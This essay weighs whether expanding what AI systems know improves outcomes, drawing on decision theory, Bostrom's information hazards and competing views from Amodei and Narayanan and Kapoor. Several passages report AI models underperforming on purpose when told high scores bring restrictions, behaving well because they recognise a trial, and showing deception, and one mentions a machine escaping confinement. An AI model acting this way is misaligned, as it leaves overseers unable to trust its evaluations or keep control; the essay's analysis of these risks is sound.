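# Does Expanding What AI Systems Know Improve Outcomes? The Case For and Against Broad Capability Growth

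## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A common view is that the more AI systems know, the better off humanity will be, provided people use the systems responsibly. The view concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, calculate, program and answer questions in almost any field. Its supporters expect wider knowledge to bring better medicine, faster science and cheaper expert help. Critics mostly accept those benefits but doubt that we can assume responsible use. They argue that broader capabilities also increase the damage that a malicious user could cause, or that a system could cause if people lost the ability to stop it.

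Developers face this question whenever they train a new model. They decide which data to include, which abilities to train further and who can use the model.

### How a model acquires knowledge

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. These numbers are called weights or parameters. Programmers don't write facts into the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research guided by more than 100 experts, describes how models are developed in stages. Developers first gather data from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates, private details and sometimes text on dangerous subjects. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples. With text, it usually predicts what comes next, and when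 a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A model that gets good at predicting the next line of a pharmacology textbook has, for practical purposes, learned some pharmacology. But that knowledge is spread across its weights, and developers can't simply look up whether it knows how a given toxin works. They find out by testing the model, and the results sometimes surprise them.

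Later training adds to what a model knows. Developers may train it further on selected material, such as a large collection of radiological images, or reward it for good outputs, as judged by people or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, so other developers may be able to copy what one company teaches its model.

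After training, a model can also retrieve information from a web search or a database if developers connect it to one. It processes the retrieved passages together with the question. It can therefore use information about a drug approved last week, even though no training text mentioned it. It can also use information about subjects that a developer deliberately left out through *data filtering*, the removal of text on chosen subjects before training.

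### Knowledge, capability, inclination and access

"The system knows more" can mean several things, and the dispute becomes unclear when people confuse them. *Knowledge*, in the strict sense, is the facts and methods a model learned in training and can use without looking them up. *Capability* is what a system can do, whether or not it tends to do it or is allowed to.

A riddle reproduced by Bengio and colleagues shows how much knowledge and capability can differ. It asks what lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered a sugar cube, while another wrote out intermediate steps first and arrived at the coffee bean. Presumably both had enough facts about coffee. Since early 2025, a growing share of progress has come from later training and from extra computation when a model is used, so a policy that covers only initial training data will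 leave out a good part of what makes models more capable.

*Inclination* (researchers often say propensity) is what a system tends to do with its capabilities. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but reliably refuse to do so. Testers can mistake a lack of inclination for a lack of capability. In some experiments, models scored below their usual level after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

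*Access* covers the tools a system can reach and the permissions it holds, such as an internet connection, a cloud account, or authority to run code and spend money. These matter most for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Access can vary while knowledge stays fixed. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model but give users different levels of access to its abilities. Fable is open to all users and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

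### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds about half the time. On software tasks the longest measured horizon was about five hours in January 2026 and about twelve by early March. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were still gaining quickly in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these were getting harder to measure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, notes that OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30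 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's new models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from a one-paragraph prompt. AI now writes over 90% of the company's code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Models do worse where nobody can check success automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are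 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees. The gap between benchmark results and real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons inferred from benchmark scores, at 80% success, are 33 times what OpenAI finds in its own internal work and 41 times what Google finds.

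### The argument and its condition

Written out, the claim is a short argument:

1. The more AI systems know, the more good results become possible.
2. Responsible use keeps the bad results out.
3. Responsible use can be had.
4. Therefore, expanding what AI systems know improves outcomes.

Premises 1 and 2 support only a conditional, that more knowledge improves outcomes if use is responsible. A person can accept this conditional and still oppose training the next model, for example because they doubt that use will be responsible. Premise 3 is also needed to support a policy, but everyday versions of the claim tend to leave it implicit in the word "provided".

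Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns only what becomes possible. A diagnosis that a model could supply helps a patient only if someone asks for it, believes it and acts on it. The word "improves" also needs a point of comparison. Broad growth may well be better than leaving AI systems as they are, but worse than slower growth or growth in only some subjects.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how strictly one reads "responsible". If responsible use means use from which nothing bad follows, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 becomes very hard to satisfy. If it means only that users have good intentions, premise 3 is easier to satisfy, but premise 2 is false because people with good intentions have accidents. A version worth arguing about has to specify which people or institutions must behave responsibly and what they must prevent.

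### Responsible users, developers and institutions

In ordinary speech, "responsibly" describes how users act when they mean well and take reasonable care. The corresponding failure is *misuse*, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, stress that the system may be working exactly as designed when this happens. They worry that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts.

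Much harmful knowledge is *dual-use knowledge*, meaning that it also has helpful uses, and this makes misuse harder to prevent. Virology is the standard example. Software security is another, because someone who can find a flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in. The important measure in such cases is *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. A model gives little uplift by repeating a dangerous fact found in any university library, but it could give a good deal by helping a beginner solve the many small problems that would otherwise stop them.

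An AI system can do something its user never wanted even when the user means well, and the responsibility then falls on developers. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still get around well, but it had learned the wrong goal. The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This requires a system that is capable of undermining control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Added knowledge most directly affects capability. Developers address inclination through training and opportunity by limiting access, and they use filters and monitoring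 to counter misuse.

How long a developer can keep doing this depends on how it releases the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers and poorer organisations gain a great deal from such models, but the developer cannot recall them, see what people do with them or stop users from removing the safeguards. After release, most of the burden passes to users and society.

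Finally, responsibility may lie with society's institutions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can stockpile vaccines, and firms can keep offline backups to rebuild from after a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues group such measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. They find little concrete evidence so far on how well these measures work against harms from AI.

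Responsible use in the full sense required by premise 2 therefore depends on well-meaning users, developers who maintain working safeguards, and institutions that catch what both miss. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a country with good DNA screening can tolerate a chatbot with weaker safeguards. How much weakness is tolerable depends on how bad the worst failure would be. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the harms are recoverable, responsible use most of the time may be enough, because people can learn from the failures. If a failure could cause an existential catastrophe, premise 3 has to hold almost without exception, because there would be no chance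 to recover and correct the mistake.

### Three positions and the questions that divide them

*Broad capability growth* means improving a general model across all domains at once, without holding any back. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general models at a given time, have mostly worked this way. Grey and Segerie argue that danger naturally grows with capability: a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. *Selective growth* would advance some domains and leave others behind, by filtering data, training specialised systems or restricting who can use certain abilities.

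Three positions have formed around the claim:

- **Expand broadly.** Developers should go on improving general models in every domain and deal with the dangers through safeguards, law and better defences.
- **Expand selectively.** Developers should advance the knowledge that does mostly good and hold back the comparatively small part that could do great harm.
- **Slow or stop.** Developers should halt broad growth, or practise *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

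People who hold these positions give different answers to the following questions:

- Does more knowledge always help a decision-maker, or can it do harm?
- How much do ordinary users gain, in practice, from more knowledgeable AI?
- How much does AI add to what a person intent on harm could already do?
- Do systems become harder to correct and stop as they become more capable?
- Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out of a model without spoiling the useful rest?
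- Can users, developers and institutions be brought to act responsibly, and soon enough?
- How should anyone weigh large, likely benefits against an uncertain chance of catastrophe?

Someone who mainly fears misuse, and who thinks dangerous subjects can be removed from a model without damaging its other abilities, has good reason to favour selective growth. Removing virology would do less to reassure someone who mainly fears misalignment. It would take away one means of doing harm but leave the larger problem, because they worry about general abilities such as planning and deception, which grow as a model gets better at useful work.

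## When more knowledge helps a decision-maker and when it does harm

The view that more knowledge leads to better outcomes has solid support in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information before making a choice. The proof applies to anyone who acts on beliefs and goals, including a patient who asks a medical model about a drug and a burglar who asks about alarm systems.

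### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle about evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs its history. Suppose a gambler knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, and she correctly works out from this the probability that Eclipse will win. The puzzle is why she should prefer a probability based on more facts, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that she can expect to bet at least as well, and often better, with the fuller evidence. He was not the first to see this. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left unpublished at his death in 1930, contains a similar proof, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

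In Good's set-up, a person must choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on. How good each act turns out to be depends on facts that the person is unsure of. An ideal decision-maker chooses the act with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Before choosing, the person can look at a signal, such as a test, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The theorem is:

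Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Here P(Eₖ) is the probability of a result, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of an act given that result. On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best act for it. On the right, the person picks one act for all results, without seeing which one occurred.

The proof relies on the fact that someone who looks at the signal can still choose the act that seemed best beforehand. Looking therefore can't lower the expected value of the decision. If some result makes a different act better, the person can switch and expect to do better. Looking leaves the expected value unchanged only if the original choice would still be among the best after every possible result. The theorem concerns expectations, so a true but unrepresentative piece of evidence can still lead someone to a worse choice in a particular case.

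Good compared having some information with having none, whereas the statistician David Blackwell, in the early 1950s, compared one source of information with another. He counted one source as at least as informative as another if someone with the first source's results could imitate the second's by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every ideal decision-maker, whatever their goals and starting beliefs, does at least as well with the first source. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, if one model knows more medicine and another knows more law, which is better depends on the user.

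### A worked example

Suppose a patient has an illness with probability 0.3. Treatment is worth +10 if the patient is ill and −4 if the patient is healthy, because of side effects. No treatment is worth 0. Without a test, treatment has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so the patient should accept it, but only by a small margin. A perfect test lets the patient take the treatment only when ill, which raises the expected value to 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the test is worth 2.8.

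An imperfect test is worth less. One that is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy patients is worth 2.22, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.48. A test that is right 51% of the time is worth nothing, because treatment has a slightly positive expected value even after a negative result, so the patient would accept it either way.

So far every user has wanted to get well. Now suppose that a developer gives the same knowledge to a large population, and that a share q of the users turn it to harm, each costing other people L. The average result per user is (1 − q) × 2.8 − q × L, which falls to zero at:

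q = 2.8 / (2.8 + L)

If L is 280, a hundred times what an honest user gains, the net benefit falls to zero when about one user in a hundred is malicious. If L is 2.8 million, it falls to zero at about one in a million. So knowledge that helps nearly everyone who uses it can still do more harm than good.

For a fair comparison, L should include only the harm that malicious users couldn't have done anyway (their uplift). Safeguards that stop 99% of harmful attempts would raise the break-even share in the second case from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. Much of the dispute over misuse is about the sizes of q and L.

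### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

Good's proof assumes that looking at the information changes the decision-maker's beliefs and nothing else that matters. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz, 2021) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. A reader can choose a crime novel or a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. If she learns for free who the villain is before she chooses, the novel loses its appeal and she settles for the biography, which she enjoys less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

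Information can also do harm because other people react to it. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their harvests will fail, and each thinks it equally likely to be their own. A good harvest is worth 100. If they sign an agreement to share whatever survives, each is sure of 50. But if a forecaster tells them both which harvest will fail before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before hearing the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they dislike risk, both would prefer at that point that the forecaster keep quiet, even though the forecast is true, free and available to both.

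*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who trade claims on next year's corn. Each will have 200 units with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. Someone who secretly learns which will happen can sell claims that will turn out worthless and buy ones that will pay, which raises that person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone gets the news, prices adjust at once, people keep the corn they already had, and expected utility stays at 9.54. When people start with different holdings and dislike risk, public news can leave them worse off, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer showed that they would even pay a knowledgeable outsider to say nothing until they had traded.

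This result holds only if nobody can use the news productively. When Hirshleifer let people in his model choose what to invest in, public information became useful because everyone could invest for the coming harvest. Much of what people hope to get from AI is productive in this way. A new drug, for example, still cures people when everyone knows the formula. The Hirshleifer effect is a bigger worry for forecasts and knowledge about individuals.

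For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *Information Hazards* (2011) what might happen to health insurance if customers could learn their genetic risks but insurers could not. People at high risk would buy more cover, insurers would raise premiums, and people at low risk would leave, which would push premiums up again. He thinks the market is unlikely to collapse completely, since much of the variation in health is not genetic. Publicly funded universal health care would avoid the problem.

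A person's knowledge can weaken them in a contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Bostrom notes that a driver might win by wearing a blindfold, because the other driver can see that the blindfolded one won't be able to swerve in time.

A group can suffer without a contest, even when each member uses information sensibly. In another of Bostrom's examples, hundreds of music fans drive to a festival and reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of guessing the right road. In thick fog they guess independently, and about two-thirds of them get there. In clear weather they can see the cars ahead. Once the first two have turned the same way, it makes sense for everyone behind to follow, so there is at least one chance in nine that they all get lost.

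The theorem also measures success by the goals of the person who gets the information. A burglar who learns when a family will be away makes better decisions by a burglar's standards, but the family is worse off. Bostrom calls this an *enemy hazard* and applies the idea to military research, where a country may have to fight against weapons it invented. The worry about misalignment is similar, since more knowledge will generally help an AI agent achieve whatever goals it has. Bostrom warned in 2011 that a machine that reasons better than any human might talk or hack its way out of confinement, even if it could only exchange text with people.

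Unlike ideal decision-makers, real people often don't know how far to trust a source. If the patient in the worked example simply obeys the test that is right 51% of the time, the expected value is about 0.16, compared with 0.2 from ignoring the test. True information can mislead people even when it is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment that Bostrom describes, people who saw a higher number on a wheel of fortune then tended to give a higher estimate of the number of countries in Africa. Learning about such biases doesn't reliably correct them, because it can also give people clever reasons to dismiss others' objections.

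Lastly, getting information usually takes money or time. A perfect test that costs 3 leaves the patient worse off, because the patient gains only 2.8 from it. Reading and checking take time, which is why some lawyers hide an incriminating document among thousands of irrelevant ones. People also sometimes spend far more on information than it is worth to society. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to make $90 by betting on their own horse, they will still share the cost of the race. Heavy private spending on new knowledge therefore doesn't prove that society gains as much as the spenders hope to gain.

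### Information hazards

Bostrom calls these problems *information hazards*, which are risks that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He sets aside false information, though it can also do harm. He catalogues the hazards without estimating how common or serious they are compared with the benefits of information.

Part of the catalogue classifies dangerous information by its form. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. Merely showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build one. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. A would-be attacker has many options and may not know which are promising, so public discussion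 of a country's worst weaknesses can save the attacker a long search.

A developer who removes dangerous data from a model has dealt with the data hazard, but the model's general reasoning may still help someone find an idea or choose among known methods.

Bostrom also describes *development hazards*, which come from progress itself, regardless of who is competing. Physicists who studied the atom out of curiosity laid the foundations for the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed perhaps 200,000 people. Even improvements in farming and medicine can bring problems such as overpopulation. Bostrom argues that a development with a serious risk may still be well worth having, so he doesn't conclude that people should avoid such research.

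He does not conclude in favour of secrecy either. In many cases, he writes, the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. Sometimes the danger comes from partial knowledge, and the remedy is to tell people more. Officials who want to keep something secret may also be protecting their own power. At the end of the paper he sets out two possible responses without choosing between them. Society could decide more carefully which fields to promote, leave alone or hold back. Or it could defend free inquiry almost without exception, on the grounds that exceptions would weaken a valuable and fragile habit of seeking and telling the truth.

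### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the worked example, harm adds up one user at a time. But in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a technology let a few people or governments devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

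Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization, partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would probably have failed, because scientists could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without hinting at the reason, and others would have made the discovery independently. If governments had banned glass after the first attacks, pieces of it would still have been lying everywhere. Most people would never have built such a bomb, but a few would have done so out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

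The hypothesis states that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this phrase Bostrom means three things:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no dependable way to solve its most important problems of international cooperation.
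- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. It doesn't have to be an existential catastrophe.

Easy nuclear weapons are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A technology might instead give an advantage to whichever government strikes first, so that each attacks out of fear of the other. Or it might lead millions of ordinary people to do small amounts of damage that add up to a disaster, as they would if global warming were much more severe. Careful people can also make terrible mistakes. Before a US nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of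 lithium, and the explosion reached 15. A similar oversight in a more dangerous experiment could have ended civilisation. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible reason for governments to strike first. He also suggests that a company racing to build superintelligent AI might release it before it was safe because a more reckless rival was close behind.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, the figure used in the worked example, would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the threatened punishment. Halving the number of such people would halve the expected harm in the worked example, but he thinks it might reduce the risk from a black ball by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and in the worst cases one attacker is enough.

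He rejects a complete halt to technological progress because it would be nearly impossible and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He supports *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems for detecting disease outbreaks. This fits best with selective growth in AI. But he thinks that if defence remained much harder than attack, this approach would only buy time. General protection would need far stronger global governance and policing that could stop almost any attack in advance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. This system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

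Critics can easily object to this remedy because a government with that much information could crush any opposition, and a corrupt world government might never lose power. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and leaves open whether the protection would be worth them. His earlier paper on information hazards lists permanent totalitarianism among the worst things new technology could cause. Building the system could therefore cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

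There is also little evidence for the hypothesis. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responds to people who warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means. He says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them, and he worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases will produce bad policy. A defender can fairly reply that a true black ball might not appear in any trend, because everything could look normal until someone published the method. But that makes the hypothesis very hard to test, and because it sets no date, no number of safe years could refute it. Bostrom himself calls its truth an open question and says only that nobody should be confident that it is false.

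The urn comparison may also make an invention's danger look more fixed than it is. The danger depends partly on what else a civilisation has invented. An engineered virus is much less dangerous to a society that can detect it early and make a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom allows for this by imagining strings between the balls and textures that hint at their colours, and the order of inventions is central to differential development. But if the same general advances produce both the virus and the vaccine, delaying the virus may also delay the vaccine.

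Delay also does harm. In a note to the paper, Bostrom describes a "bleeding world", which is already losing a great deal of value while it waits for better technology. For example, people die of ageing and suffer from conditions that future medicine might cure. The more weight someone gives these losses, the stronger the evidence of a black ball they should demand before supporting a slowdown.

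## The case for expanding what AI systems know

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the fullest optimistic account of what more capable AI could do. Amodei worked as a biologist before he turned to AI, and he now runs Anthropic, which sells the technology whose benefits he describes. He warns that his forecasts are guesses and could easily be wrong.

### Faster biology and medicine

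Amodei imagines AI systems that together amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks how much that would speed up research. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output that one more unit of an input brings. Extra intelligence helps a field only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. In biology, he says, good data and time are scarce. Cells can take days to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take decades. The body is so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one change, and clinical trials add bureaucracy.

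Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse their data but can't supply more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist, which would design experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and invent new methods. He puts most weight on new methods because he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that good ideas were scarce. He also points out that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters, and that many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work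 on them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

The figure of 100 years assumes that AI speeds up the rest of biology as much as the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and AI speeds up only them, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times the old one, which gives 55 years of progress in ten. Amodei thinks the rest would speed up just as much because it mostly follows from the major discoveries. His evidence about skill also has another possible explanation. Successful researchers attract money, staff and equipment, which would help them succeed again even if ideas were plentiful. And CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity partly because we now know that it worked. In 1990 it would have been hard to tell apart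 from other bacterial curiosities that would lead nowhere.

He is less worried about clinical trials than many people are. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life. Approval comes faster when something works very well. The mRNA vaccines against COVID took nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. Even so, he strongly doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, since researchers must repeat experiments and learn from each round.

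This supports better AI in medicine, but it doesn't yet show that AI needs to improve at everything. Amodei's own proof of principle is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which he grants is a narrow tool. Someone who wants the cures but fears broader AI capabilities could reasonably ask for more programs like AlphaFold.

### Whether knowledge in one field helps in others

Supporters of broad growth can answer that a specialised program won't do what a virtual biologist would. A working biologist writes code, uses statistics, borrows techniques from chemistry and physics, and explains results to regulators. Amodei also thinks researchers who were better at connecting existing knowledge could make hundreds of discoveries. CRISPR is again a good example, because nobody in the 1980s would have listed an odd feature of bacteria among the facts medicine most needed. A developer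 who trained a model only on text of obvious medical value would probably leave out the next such fact.

That is a strong argument against very narrow models, but a much weaker one against leaving out a few dangerous subjects. CRISPR connected one part of biology with another, but that is no reason to think a model must know how to make nerve gas before it can suggest a cancer drug. Researchers could measure how much a subject contributes by training two models that are alike except that one never sees it, then comparing them on everything else. The contribution surely differs between subjects. Mathematics and programming help with almost any technical work, whereas instructions for growing a particular virus probably help with little else. Programming is a difficult case for supporters of selective growth because it is dual-use and also extremely useful in other fields.

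### Defenders need the knowledge too

Leaving knowledge out of AI systems because attackers could use it may also deprive defenders of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has this as a main theme. Their clearest example is software security. Google's fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, find security problems in open-source software more effectively now that Google has added language models to them. If developers made their models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train models of their own.

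*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same two authors, supports this with some history. Automated tools that anyone could download for free have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still came out ahead, partly because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider could. The essay acknowledges that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

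The precedent is encouraging, but it describes the eventual outcome, and a great deal of harm can happen before then. A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that attackers needn't wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. So a lot depends on who gets a new ability first. The argument supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos product does, at least as much as it supports giving everyone more capable models.

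This argument applies only partly to biology. Protecting millions of people takes far longer than patching software, and nine months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on the physical steps an attacker must complete, such as buying materials, using specialised equipment and acquiring hands-on skill. Suppliers can screen orders whether or not AI helped the customer. AI can improve that screening, and better vaccine design would also help, so there is a good defensive case for growth in those areas. The case for teaching general models how to make a virus more contagious is far weaker.

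### AI as normal technology

More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, which change society slowly because people must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. In slides summarising their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

According to the essay, most of the danger lies in how people deploy AI, so most of the remedy lies there too. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email. The same words could serve a marketing campaign, and the model can't distinguish the two uses because the harm comes from how the fraudster combines the email with personal details and stolen passwords. The essay argues that email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people better than a model that refuses to write persuasively.

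They favour *resilience*, a society's ability to keep working through a shock. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They count removing dual-use abilities from models as nonproliferation, so they oppose selective growth as well as a slowdown. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they think restrictions would work for a few months and then have to become harsher. Restriction also concentrates the market. If many products rely on one model, a single weakness exposes them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. As a precedent, they cite the US government's restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, imposed because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the limits, and online banking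 now depends on encryption.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about loss of control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could find out. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well in smaller jobs. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

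Trying a system in smaller jobs first works well if the system is merely clumsy, but badly if it behaves well because it recognises the trial. The models that scored low when restrictions were at stake suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that better AI is also better at detecting deception, and that developers can examine a model's internals. They say that how much these advantages help depends on a system's design and on how much people invest in studying it.

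Someone also has to build resilience, and the later essay acknowledges that US policy on it has been underwhelming so far. A country that expands first is betting that its hospitals, laboratories and power companies will catch up in time. The authors also recognise that some of their recommendations, including open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for mistakes that show up early, but governments can't undo the release of an open-weight model by changing policy.

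Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about economic change and still be wrong about how dangerous AI is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens writes that they are probably close to right about jobs in 2035 but not about how deeply AI could change human life. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption is weak evidence about misuse, and they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Their position also supports broad capability growth less than it may seem to. Narayanan sums up the policy in his slides as improving resilience and promoting diffusion, and a country can spread the use of existing models without hurrying to train stronger ones.

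### What delay costs

Supporters of expansion also point to the lives lost in what Bostrom calls a "bleeding world", and some have personal reasons for doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he became a biologist to look for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

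However, a year's delay in AI can delay treatment by less than a year. If a promising drug is in the middle of a five-year trial, a better model released this spring won't bring it to patients much sooner. Doctors and laboratories may also have years of new benefits to gain from the models they already have. The two main cases for expansion conflict over how much delay matters. Amodei thinks intelligence is often the scarce input, so delay does great harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow adoption holds benefits back, then delaying the next model does much less harm, and a government that wants to save lives should put more effort into getting hospitals to use the current one.

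The argument also applies most directly to medicine and to whatever general abilities medical research turns out to need. Faster progress brings dangers sooner, as well as cures. If a century of progress in biology happened in ten years, institutions would have only those ten years to prepare for a century's worth of ways to do harm.

### Capable models as objects of study

Researchers can't learn to detect deception by studying a system too simple to deceive anyone, so safety work needs capable models. Some of that work also needs them as tools. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that much safety research requires.

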